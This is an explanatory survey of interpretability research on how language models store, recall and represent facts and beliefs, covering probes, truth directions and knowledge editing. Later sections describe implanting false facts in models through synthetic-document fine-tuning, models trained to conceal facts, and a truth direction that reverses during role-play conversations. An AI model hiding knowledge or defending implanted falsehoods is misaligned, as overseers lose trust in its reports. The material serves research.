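A world model covers a whole system, such as every square of a board. Most questions people ask language models are about single facts, which a network might get right without modelling how those facts fit together. To ask whether a network "knows" that Paris is the capital of France, we need to say where we expect to find the fact. A fact is *stored* if training has left the weights able to produce it without help from the prompt. It is *active* if the activations for the current input carry it, and *stated* if the output expresses it.

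A fact can be stored in a network, active during a computation, or stated in the output, and often only some of these are true. At any moment, almost everything a network has stored is inactive. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Texas" was active but the model didn't state it. If a prompt says that the capital of an invented country is Lenn, that fact can be active and stated without being stored, and the network can no longer answer once we delete the sentence. A network can also state a capital it hasn't stored, by guessing a large city that happens to be correct.

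### How a transformer recalls a capital

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, gave an influential account of recall in two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Applied to "The capital of France is", it has three steps:

1. **Enrichment.** In the early layers, MLPs add information about France to the activation for "France". Much of it has nothing to do with the question, such as the country's language and continent.
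2. **Relation.** The activation for the last token, "is", takes in information from "capital of".
3. **Extraction.** In later layers, attention copies the capital from the activation for "France" to the activation for "is", which then gives "Paris" a high score.

To test for enrichment, Geva and colleagues converted the subject's activation at each layer into scores for words. More of the top-scoring words were related to the subject in later layers, but this number fell sharply when the researchers cancelled the contributions of the early MLPs. To test for extraction, they blocked attention from the last token to the subject. Blocking it in the middle and upper layers made the right answer much less likely.

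Enrichment is useful because a transformer of this kind computes each word's activation from only that word and the ones before it. In "France has its capital in", the model computes the activation for "France" without using the words that follow, so it can't select only the attribute it will need. "Paris" may therefore be active in a prompt about French cheese.

Later work complicated the last step. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that several components contribute to the answer separately and that their contributions add up. Some promote attributes of the subject, whatever the question. Others promote plausible answers to the question, whatever the subject. These made-up scores show how that can work:

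| Next word | Score from "France" | Score from "capital of" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| French | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Rome | 0 | 4 | 4 |

"Paris" is the network's top answer, although it ranks first in neither contribution. If this is how a network recalls the capital, no single component retrieves the fact, and a researcher who looks for one will find only part of the mechanism.

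### Editing a fact and finding it

A year before Geva and colleagues' study, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to locate facts more precisely in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing, in which they added noise to the subject's tokens and then restored the original activations one at a time. Restoring middle-layer activations at the subject's last token had a large effect. They then edited the weights of a single MLP in that region and could make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This result suggests, but does not prove, that the MLP had stored the tower's location.

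Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it identifies. The researchers found almost no such relationship. Some layers were easier to edit than others, but once they accounted for which layer was edited, the tracing results barely helped predict whether an edit would succeed.

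This is possible because each layer adds to a running total. Suppose an early layer adds 5 to the score for "Paris" whenever the subject is France. An editor could leave that layer alone and change a later one so that, for the same subject, it subtracts 5 from "Paris" and adds 5 to "Rome". The model would now answer "Rome", although the later layer contained nothing about France before the edit. A successful edit therefore shows only that the edited layer can control the answer. Tracing, which restores activations, shows where the fact is active but not which weights put it there.

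A network may not store a fact in a single place. *Knowledge Localization* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that, for many facts, rewording the question changed which neurons seemed responsible. Geva and colleagues had also found signs that attention heads store some associations. So it is safer to claim that the weights store a fact than that a particular MLP does.

### The reversal curse

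In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned language models on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could then complete sentences in that order, but when asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, they gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. The researchers also found that GPT-4 could name a real celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

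This fits the account of recall. If training makes the early MLPs add his mother's name to the activation for "Tom Cruise", that doesn't make them add "Tom Cruise" to the activation for her name. The same models can usually reverse "A is B" when the sentence is in the prompt, so the reversal curse applies to stored facts but not to active ones.

If a network can answer in only one direction, whether it knows the fact depends on what we count as a fact. "A is B" and "B is A" are the same fact about the world, and someone who understood the first sentence would ordinarily accept the second. The network has stored something narrower, a link that leads from one name to another. People have a milder version of this problem. Someone who can read a foreign word but not recall it is usually said to half know the word.

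Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, argue that the network stores the reverse link but fails to recall it. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as Oasis playing its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question ran in the original direction, but 74% when it ran in reverse. On multiple-choice questions, nine models did better in reverse, and the other four did about equally well in both directions.

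This doesn't prove that the models have a two-way association. If "Oasis" is one of the options, a model with only a one-way link can start from that name, recall where the band first played and compare the result with the question. The same explanation would cover the study's finding that written reasoning helped GPT-5 more on reverse questions (19 points) than on direct ones (12 points). While reasoning, a model can list bands and check each one in the easy direction.

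### Stored but hard to recall

Calderon and colleagues also measured how often models fail to recall facts they have stored. They count a fact as stored if the model can supply it in its original context. One test gives the model the Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears and has the model continue it. The other turns the last sentence into a question. The model must succeed in more than half of its gradable responses on at least one of these tests. To *know* the fact, it must pass the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions, two in each direction.

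By these standards, leading models of late 2025 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't directly recall 26% to 34%. Written reasoning reduced that to 11% or 12%. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3% of the stored rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the stored popular ones.

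The definitions create part of the gap between storing and knowing, because passing one test out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. A model with a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66% (0.9⁴), even if ordinary questions were no harder for it than the original text. The distortion is probably smaller than this, since a model that passes one test on a fact is more likely to pass the others. The comparison between direct and reverse questions avoids this distortion, because each type has two phrasings.

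### Definitions of knowledge

Philosophers have long debated what knowledge requires beyond getting the answer right. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, took five definitions from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, and worked out how each might apply to a language model:

| Definition | What it requires | How one might test a model |
| --- | --- | --- |
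| True belief | The claim is true, and the model is confident of it and of everything that follows from it. | Ask about its consequences and look for contradictions. |
| Justified true belief | The model is confident of a true claim and has a justification. | Check its reasoning, or trace the claim to training data. |
| Basic knowledge | Knowledge is a state of its own, which we can't break down further. | Look for the claim in a separate "knowledge bank". |
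| Virtuous belief | The model reaches a true claim by a process aimed at truth. | Check that it recalled the answer from reliable data instead of guessing. |
| Useful belief | The belief leads to other correct predictions. | Ask about relevant related facts. |

In some of these tests, Llama 3 8B answered that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals don't lay eggs. These answers contradict each other, so by the first definition the model doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. By the second definition it does know this, because it could explain step by step why platypuses count as mammals. It also knows it by the last, since "mammals don't lay eggs" is right in nearly every case.

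The first definition seems too strict. Plenty of people who know what a platypus is would agree that mammals don't lay eggs, because they take the sentence as a rule with exceptions. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. If people did, anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would know all the theorems. But the second test is too easy to pass, because a model can produce a plausible explanation that played no part in its answer.

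Requiring a reliable process at least makes interpretability relevant. If a model still answers "Paris" when we remove "France" from the prompt, it was probably guessing, whereas if the answer depends on the enriched activation for "France", it was recalling the fact. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists, and this definition was the most popular among philosophers (62% agreed) and tied for most popular among computer scientists (57%). The two groups disagreed more about current models, with 11% of the philosophers saying that language models know things, compared with 34% of the computer scientists.

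All of these definitions assume that we can already identify the knower and its claims. Flint (2021), in the forum series *The accumulation of knowledge*, asks the more basic question of what it would mean, physically, for knowledge to build up in some part of the world. Resemblance can't be the test, since a map saved as a computer file looks nothing like the coast. To show that containing information isn't enough either, Flint imagines a go-kart that drives straight until it hits a wall, then corrects its course, while recording everything on a hard drive. The drive contains more information about the track than a kart that plans its turns would need, but the recording kart never uses it.

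In *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, Flint therefore considers defining knowledge by its effect on action. If a right turn is swapped for a left one just as a kart reaches it, the planning kart will take the turn worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it has already committed to going right. The recording kart will do equally well either way. The definition correctly implies that the planning kart has knowledge and the recording kart doesn't, but it fails for a ship whose crew draws an accurate map of a coast and then sinks with it. The map affected nobody's actions, yet it would be odd to deny that the crew had gained knowledge.

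A fact a network stores but never uses is like that map. Charlie Steiner suggested in a comment on Flint's post that we count the map as knowledge because we expect somebody could read it. For a network, the possible readers include its own later layers and a researcher with a probe. If only the researcher can read the fact, it is much less clear that the network knows it.

### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

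Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, offer a definition that makes the two readers comparable. Take a question, collect plausible answers and give each one a score. The degree of knowledge, *K*, is:

*K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)*

An *external* score uses only the probabilities of the network's output. An *internal* score can also use its activations. A network has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average *K* than every external score does. Here are invented scores for the capital of France, with two correct answers and three wrong ones:

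| Answer | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lyon | No | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Paris | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Marseille | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| City of Paris | Yes | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| London | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |

There are 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. By the external score, "Paris" scores higher than "Marseille" and "London", and "City of Paris" scores higher than only "London", so *K* is 3/6 = 0.5. By the internal score, both correct answers score higher than all three wrong ones, so *K* is 1.

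The researchers asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions each, on who a person married, who made a product, which label a musician recorded for and who wrote a book. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer by hand if it wasn't among them. Another language model marked the answers. The internal score came from a linear probe. The external scores were the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would call the answer correct when asked.

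The probe gave the highest *K* for every model and every type of question. On average, its *K* was 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. In 9% of questions (7.2% by a stricter count), the probe ranked the right answer first although the model hadn't produced it in 1,000 attempts. These answers were very unlikely but not impossible, since an answer with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of not appearing in 1,000 attempts.

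One of their examples is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both correct answers above all four wrong ones. But it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 chance of being correct and "Volvo" 0.080, so it would have rejected all six answers if used to classify them one at a time. *K* measures only whether the order is right, so it can be perfect even when the probe gives the correct answers low scores.

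The probe also made many mistakes. When the researchers used it to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Even when the list always included the right answer, accuracy rose only to 32%.

### Whether the probe adds the knowledge

The knowledge of who makes the B58 can't have come from the probe's training, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed overlapping facts. The probe could still have learned what right answers look like. The right answers in its training data all matched the names in Wikidata, a public database, whereas the wrong ones came from sampling at a setting that makes the output more random. The right answers that the researchers added to the test by hand also came from Wikidata, so some of the probe's success might be due to their form.

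A fair test would compare the probe with a classifier that receives only the text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) requires this comparison and counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats a baseline built from features of the question. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, had models write conclusions to logical arguments and trained probes to predict which ones were right. Ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted this at least as well as the probes did. However, the models failed mostly by writing fragments, which is less of a problem when the answer is a name.

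Another worry is that the probe detects familiarity. Networks do seem to register whether they can answer a question. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026), a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B separated questions the model could answer from ones it always got wrong, before the model had produced any tokens. Given a random question of each kind, the probe scored the answerable one higher 95% of the time. Question length or subject popularity predicted answerability only slightly better than chance. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) goes further, using how activity is spread across neurons to separate a model's familiarity with a person or thing from its reliability about it.

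Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mainly on questions that the model could answer, using one right and one wrong answer to each, so that familiarity with the question couldn't distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. *K* also compares only answers to the same question. But familiarity with a pairing of subject and answer is harder to exclude. "Volvo B58" and "Volvo Buses" may have appeared together often in the training text, and an activation could reflect this without representing that Volvo Buses makes the B58. For a question about manufacturers, recall may consist mostly of this kind of association. A better test would use questions where the right and wrong answers are both closely associated with the subject, such as a writer's spouse and co-author.

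Calderon and colleagues reply instead that a better prompt may bring out facts that seem hidden. Gekhman and colleagues' definition averages over all wordings of a question, but they used only one to save computation, so all 1,000 failures came from the same prompt. If the model would have said "Volvo Buses" when continuing an article about buses, the fact was hard to recall but not hidden from the output in general.

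### Right inside, wrong outside

Even when a probe is more accurate than a model's answers, the model's output probabilities may already indicate the right answer. Villuri and colleagues asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" all 1,200 times, though only half the conclusions followed. When they picked one valid and one invalid conclusion at random, a probe scored the valid one higher 96% of the time. The model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no" was higher for the valid one 89% of the time.

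Suppose this difference is 5 for a valid conclusion and 3 for an invalid one. Both are above zero, so the model outputs "yes" for both, but subtracting 4 from each would make both answers right. The researchers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% by fitting one such number. Giving the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the difference in scores almost disappeared.

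This is a good reason to doubt studies that compare a probe only with a model's stated answers. It is a weaker objection to *Inside-Out*. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change their order, so a bad threshold can't lower *K*. One of Gekhman and colleagues' external scores was also already the probability that the model would label an answer correct. In addition, Villuri and colleagues tested logic and simple mazes rather than stored facts.

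*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger gap. Ding and Zhang gave eight models 80 questions about cause and effect whose prompts contradicted common sense, for instance by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe recovered the answer that the prompt supports at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were right 35% to 52.5% of the time. Adjusting the output probabilities barely helped Qwen2.5-7B, but the model could state the answer when the question was changed. It was right 98.8% of the time when asked to choose between "A → B" and "B → A", compared with 26.3% for the ordinary yes-or-no question.

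Ding and Zhang acknowledge that the format of the questions partly gave away the answers to their probe, and they rely on a more carefully controlled set to show that the probe reads causal direction. Qwen2.5-14B's own answers on that set were also all correct, so the result supports their claim about the probe but provides no evidence of a gap between the probe's readings and the model's answers. Removing the probe's direction from Qwen2.5-7B nearly eliminated the difference between its outputs for a question and its reverse, but pushing activations along that direction didn't reliably change any answers.

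Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) use an even simpler task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*. The prompt defines KEY1 as "apple", continues with hundreds of filler tokens, defines KEY2 as "banana" and ends with a question about KEY1's value. When Qwen2.5-3B gave the wrong word, a probe on its final layer could still recover the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. That baseline is too low because the prompt contains only two candidate words. A probe that could detect both words and tell which one the model was about to output would get the right answer by elimination. The activation might show only that "apple" had appeared somewhere in the prompt, not that it belonged to KEY1. In a test with longer filler, repeating the right pairing near the question raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 399 out of 400.

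The answers in both of these studies came from the prompt. They were at least partly active, but nobody had shown that the weights stored them. To test whether a model still stores a fact it won't state, researchers can borrow a police method in which an examiner mixes a real detail of a crime with invented ones and watches for signs that the suspect recognises the real one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) looks for such signs in activations. The signs still appeared in models trained to conceal a fact, but after "unlearning", which is further training meant to remove knowledge, the signal fell to the level for facts the model had never learned. This drop also helps to answer the objection that the method supplies the knowledge, since the signal disappeared when the network changed.

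## When an internal state counts as a belief

A network can represent a statement without treating it as true. If a language model writes lines for a character who thinks Rome is the capital of France, a probe might well recover both "Rome" and "capital of France" from the model's activations. The probe might recover the same two things if the model were correcting the character's mistake. A network believes a statement only if one of its internal states marks the statement as true and the network's output depends on that mark.

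### From concepts to attitudes

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most interpretability research finds only concepts, such as "humans", when we often need to know which proposition the network has built from them and what attitude it takes to that proposition. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The attitude matters too, because a model that represents some group of people as unsuccessful might believe that they are, have this as a goal, or only be supposing it for the sake of argument.

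Chalmers proposes "thought logging", in which a second system would read a network's computations and list its attitudes as they arise. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move. He expects thought logging to take decades to achieve.

Each existing method supplies part of such a log. Chalmers considers probes and interventions on Othello-GPT good evidence that the network has something like a belief that a particular square holds a black disc. But probing requires someone to choose each proposition in advance and know when it is true. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but they mainly find concepts, and no autoencoder could have a separate latent for every proposition. A network presumably builds propositions by joining concepts, and Feng and colleagues found signs of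 this in 2024. When a model reads that Greg lives in Italy, the activations for "Greg" and "Italy" share values in a small "binding subspace", and a probe can use these to work out who lives where. So far this works only for fixed categories such as names and countries. A model's written reasoning comes in full sentences, sometimes with goals and probabilities, but it often gives a false account of why the model answered as it did.

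A complete log would also be infinitely long, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France is arguably also disposed to accept "Paris is in France or the moon is made of cheese" and endlessly many other sentences like it. Chalmers suggests logging only the judgements that are active at a given moment, or only the most important ones.

The hardest problem may be that beliefs and desires explain behaviour only in combination. Someone who takes an umbrella may expect rain and want to stay dry, or expect sun and want shade. The philosopher Donald Davidson tried to work out people's beliefs and desires from their behaviour alone, but behaviour often fits several combinations. David Lewis started from all the physical facts about a person, and Chalmers starts from all the computational facts about a network. These additional facts rule out some combinations, but nobody has shown that they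 always leave only one.

Some people object that a network can't believe anything because it has no mind. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a looser notion, on which even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This notion helps predict what a system will do. But because it includes thermostats, we need further standards to tell which states resemble human beliefs enough to be called beliefs.

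### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards for counting an internal state as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The standards apply to states that mark statements as true or false, or assign them a level of confidence. A state can meet each standard to a different degree. Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not care about them. However, researchers can read and alter any of a model's activations, which they can't do with a person's brain.

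*Accuracy* means that the tags are mostly right where we would expect the model to know the answer. It is required because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. To test accuracy, researchers need settled facts, which excludes questions such as whether humans have free will. Nearly every true statement on a list of settled facts will also be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists, so an accurate probe may be detecting one of those properties rather than truth.

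The probes that Azaria and Mitchell presented as detecting when a model is lying did poorly on negated sentences. The original data included sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. That is about as good as guessing, even though some of the probes had been trained on other negated sentences.

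*Coherence* means that the tags fit together. If the state represents degrees of confidence, they should obey the laws of probability, such as:

*P(A) + P(not A) = 1*

The tag should also stay the same when we reword a statement, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same confidence as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If we can read tags for statements A and B, we should be able to read one for "A and B" in the same way. Without this much consistency, we couldn't say what the model's view was. We can test for this consistency without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the model's probabilities for "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

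Burns and colleagues used this idea in 2022 to find truth directions without labelled examples, by searching for directions that gave consistent answers to a statement and its opposite. But many properties other than truth are also consistent. In a complete world where Napoleon won at Waterloo, every statement is either true or false and never both, so "true in Napoleon's world" passes every test of coherence. "Believed by most Westerners" nearly passes too. Herrmann and Levinstein report that the method was also fragile when they tested it.

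*Uniformity* means that the model marks statements as true or false in the same way whatever they are about. If it does, researchers can train a probe on settled facts about cities and use it on a subject where they don't know the answers. If a direction pointed towards truth for cities but towards falsehood for plants, they would have to know in advance which way to read it for each subject. Researchers can test for uniformity by training a probe on one subject and trying it on another. Passing this test doesn't show that the probe detects truth, because a probe that detects how familiar a phrase sounds might also work on every subject.

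*Use* means that the tags affect the output as beliefs would. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's examples, it is raining and a model has to choose between taking an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. If we push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model now recommends the newspaper, that is evidence it relied on the tag. Such tests are hard to design because we seldom know how a model combines a belief with everything else that determines its output. For example, an honest guide and a dishonest one both need to know where the exit is, but they will point in different directions. Use isn't sufficient for belief either. The sentiment neuron in OpenAI's review network changed the network's text without marking any statement as true.

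Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's criteria of information and use. Coherence and uniformity are new. They make sense as criteria because truth, unlike a property such as "plural", applies to statements on every subject.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that these standards can separate belief from acceptance. A lawyer may proceed on the assumption that a client is innocent without believing it. The assumption guides the lawyer's actions and has to fit with the rest of the case, much as a belief would. But beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same across contexts, whereas what we accept depends on what we are trying to do. A probe trained and tested in one kind of context can't detect this difference, so we would have to change the context and see whether the tag changes too.

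### Truth directions that survive negation

Later work has overcome some of the problems with negation. As Friedman and Duede recount, Marks and Tegmark found that sufficiently large models have a truth direction that carries over from one dataset to another, and that editing activations along it can make a model treat a true statement as false. But the best direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the best one for negated statements. To explain this, Bürger and colleagues proposed two directions, one that separates true statements from false ones in general and another that reverses when a statement contains a negation.

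Made-up activations with two coordinates show how this could mislead a probe. The first coordinate is the general truth direction and the second is the one that reverses:

| Statement | True? | Activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan | No | (−1, −1) |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | (1, −1) |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 1) |

A probe trained only on the first two kinds of statement can succeed by adding the coordinates, which gives 2 for the true statement and −2 for the false one. For both negated statements the sum is 0, so it doesn't distinguish the true one from the false one. A probe also trained on negations has to use the first coordinate, which is right in all four cases. Azaria and Mitchell's probes may have failed for a similar reason.

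According to Friedman and Duede, Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction also works for new topics, which is progress on both accuracy and uniformity. The evidence for use is harder to interpret. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true or false and then edited its activations. An edit could change the reply in that task by making the word "False" more likely, without changing what the model relies on elsewhere. A test like the umbrella test would be more convincing because the reply doesn't mention truth.

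### A factuality direction that reverses during a conversation

All of these studies tested isolated statements. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined what happens to a truth direction when statements come after a long exchange. They worked mainly with the largest version of Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, and found a "factuality" direction as follows:

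1. They prepared yes-or-no questions about basic science and the model's identity, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and balanced them so that "yes" and "no" were right equally often.
2. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and saved the activation for the answer.
3. They trained a linear probe on 90% of the questions to separate right answers from wrong ones, and tested it on the rest.

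Because the researchers supplied the answers, they could see how the model represented answers that it would never have given. They summarised the results with a margin:

*margin = sum over questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)*

If the probe scores the right answer at 3 and the wrong one at −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question subtracts 3 instead. A negative margin means the probe now tends to rate wrong answers as more factual than right ones.

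Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day" and added two examples of reversed answers. The margin became negative, and an "ethics" direction that they had found in the same way also reversed. The probe had apparently learned something closer to "the answer to give here", which normally matches the truth because developers train chat models to answer factually. To correct this, they added opposite-day versions of the questions to the probe's training data and labelled them by their real answers, so that the new direction had to follow the facts even when the instructions called for the reverse.

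They tested this improved direction in two longer conversations, neither of which Gemma had written. In one, which other researchers had already published, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The researchers replayed each script as if Gemma had taken part, adding questions at different points. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were right:

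| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | Not reported | 0% |

The factuality direction showed a similar pattern. The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same during both conversations, while the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative. After the first conversation, for example, "Yes" tended to score as more factual than "No" on the question of whether the model has subjective experiences.

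The result was similar when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the direction switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. Science fiction stories that the model appeared to have written on request had a much weaker effect. The smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma also reversed, but the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. The method of Burns and colleagues did worse than the labelled probe, because after a long conversation the directions it found were often wrong even about generic facts.

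Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering, using a different direction taken from the activation just before the answer, because editing the answer's own activation comes too late to change it. With no earlier conversation, pushing along this direction made "yes" more likely for both sets of questions. The same push made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation but still favoured "yes" after the consciousness conversation. A developer who had tested the intervention only in the consciousness conversation would not have known that it would have the opposite effect in the chakras one. The experiment doesn't show whether the factuality direction itself affects the output, because the researchers didn't steer along it.

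### Changed beliefs, a role or the wrong label

Gemma's reversal only partly resembles a change of mind. It affected only the topic under discussion, as when one person persuades another. But the direction flipped whenever the other speaker took a turn, and a person who is arguing doesn't switch sides that way. Gemma also didn't need to come up with the strange claims itself, since scripts written by other models had the same effect.

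Lampinen and colleagues think role-play fits better. On this account, the direction tracks what is true according to the character the model is currently playing. That explains the switching, and also why stories have less effect, because someone who writes a story on request isn't claiming that it happened. But actors usually still know the facts, so we might expect some other internal state to keep marking them. The study doesn't identify one. The margin for the chakras questions partly recovered after the researchers added an exchange in which the model criticised its own earlier answers, which hints that the information survives.

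The direction may also have had the wrong label from the start. Training on opposite day rules out the label "the answer that the instructions call for", but not "the answer that fits what this speaker has said so far". Outside opposite day, the direction mostly moved with the model's own answers. It stayed the same where they remained right and reversed where they became mostly wrong. If the direction tracks what the current speaker would sincerely say, then role-play explains the reversal and "factuality" is also the wrong name. A changed belief is the least likely of these explanations.

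This also bears on whether unstable answers rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider instability perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. Each session might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have stable beliefs and say something else to please the user. The first reply is hard to defend if the "agent" changes with every turn of an argument. On the second, we would expect a good factuality direction to stay the same while the answers changed. In Gemma it reversed along with the answers, so anyone who prefers this reply has to find the stable belief somewhere else.

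### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Researchers can also implant a false fact in a model and check whether it behaves like a fact the model learned in ordinary training. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls the degree of similarity "belief depth". The researchers measure whether the model applies the fact to related problems and keeps to it when challenged, and whether its activations for the fact resemble those for true statements.

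They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. Each came with a detailed background story, because an isolated claim leaves too much open. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, the model would need to know whether a year still had the same length. The researchers compared three methods:

- **Prompting** puts the false fact into the instructions that precede the conversation. They used the most effective of 20 persuasive versions.
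- **Mechanistic editing** changes selected weights to link a subject to a new answer, as Meng and colleagues did when they moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning** continues the model's training on 40,000 invented articles, papers and other documents that treat the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One of the false facts was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than about 350°F. To see whether the model would apply it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven, safety advice for commercial bakeries and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last. Prompted and fine-tuned models usually gave answers that fitted the false fact, but edited models usually didn't. Chalmers mentions a similar weakness in earlier edits. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome still didn't name the tower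 when asked to complete "Rome has a tower called".

The difference between prompting and fine-tuning appeared when the researchers challenged the false fact. They told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked them to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but fine-tuned models mostly kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade the opposing model. Making a fine-tuned reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, didn't consistently weaken the false belief either.

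Fine-tuning worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly said the law was false. It seems wrong to say either that this model believes the law or that it doesn't. Chalmers suggests treating unstable cases like this as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing", which is also common in people.

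The results from inside the models are harder to interpret. After either prompting or fine-tuning, a standard truth probe trained on general knowledge usually rated the implanted claim true and the real fact false. So the probe barely distinguished claims that the model would soon abandon from claims that it would defend. We would expect this if truth probes detect what a model is currently going along with, as the Gemma results also suggest.

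Slocum and colleagues therefore tried a stricter test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts that the model already knew, and looked for any direction that separated the implanted falsehoods from everything true. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 facts and tested it on the one left out. The table shows the results for facts implanted by fine-tuning:

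| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the probe identify it as false? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
| Plausible earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
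| Obvious falsehoods | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Being able to pick out an implanted fact with a probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. One of the probes seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was, and the invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages. The same probe also relied on features that are active for hypothetical scenarios, which is consistent with the model treating the claim as an assumption. Both explanations could be partly right.

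Belief depth measures how similarly an implanted fact works to the other facts a model has learned. Someone who doubts that models believe anything can accept that an implanted fact is deep and still deny that the model believes it or any of the others.

### Whether next-word prediction leaves room for belief

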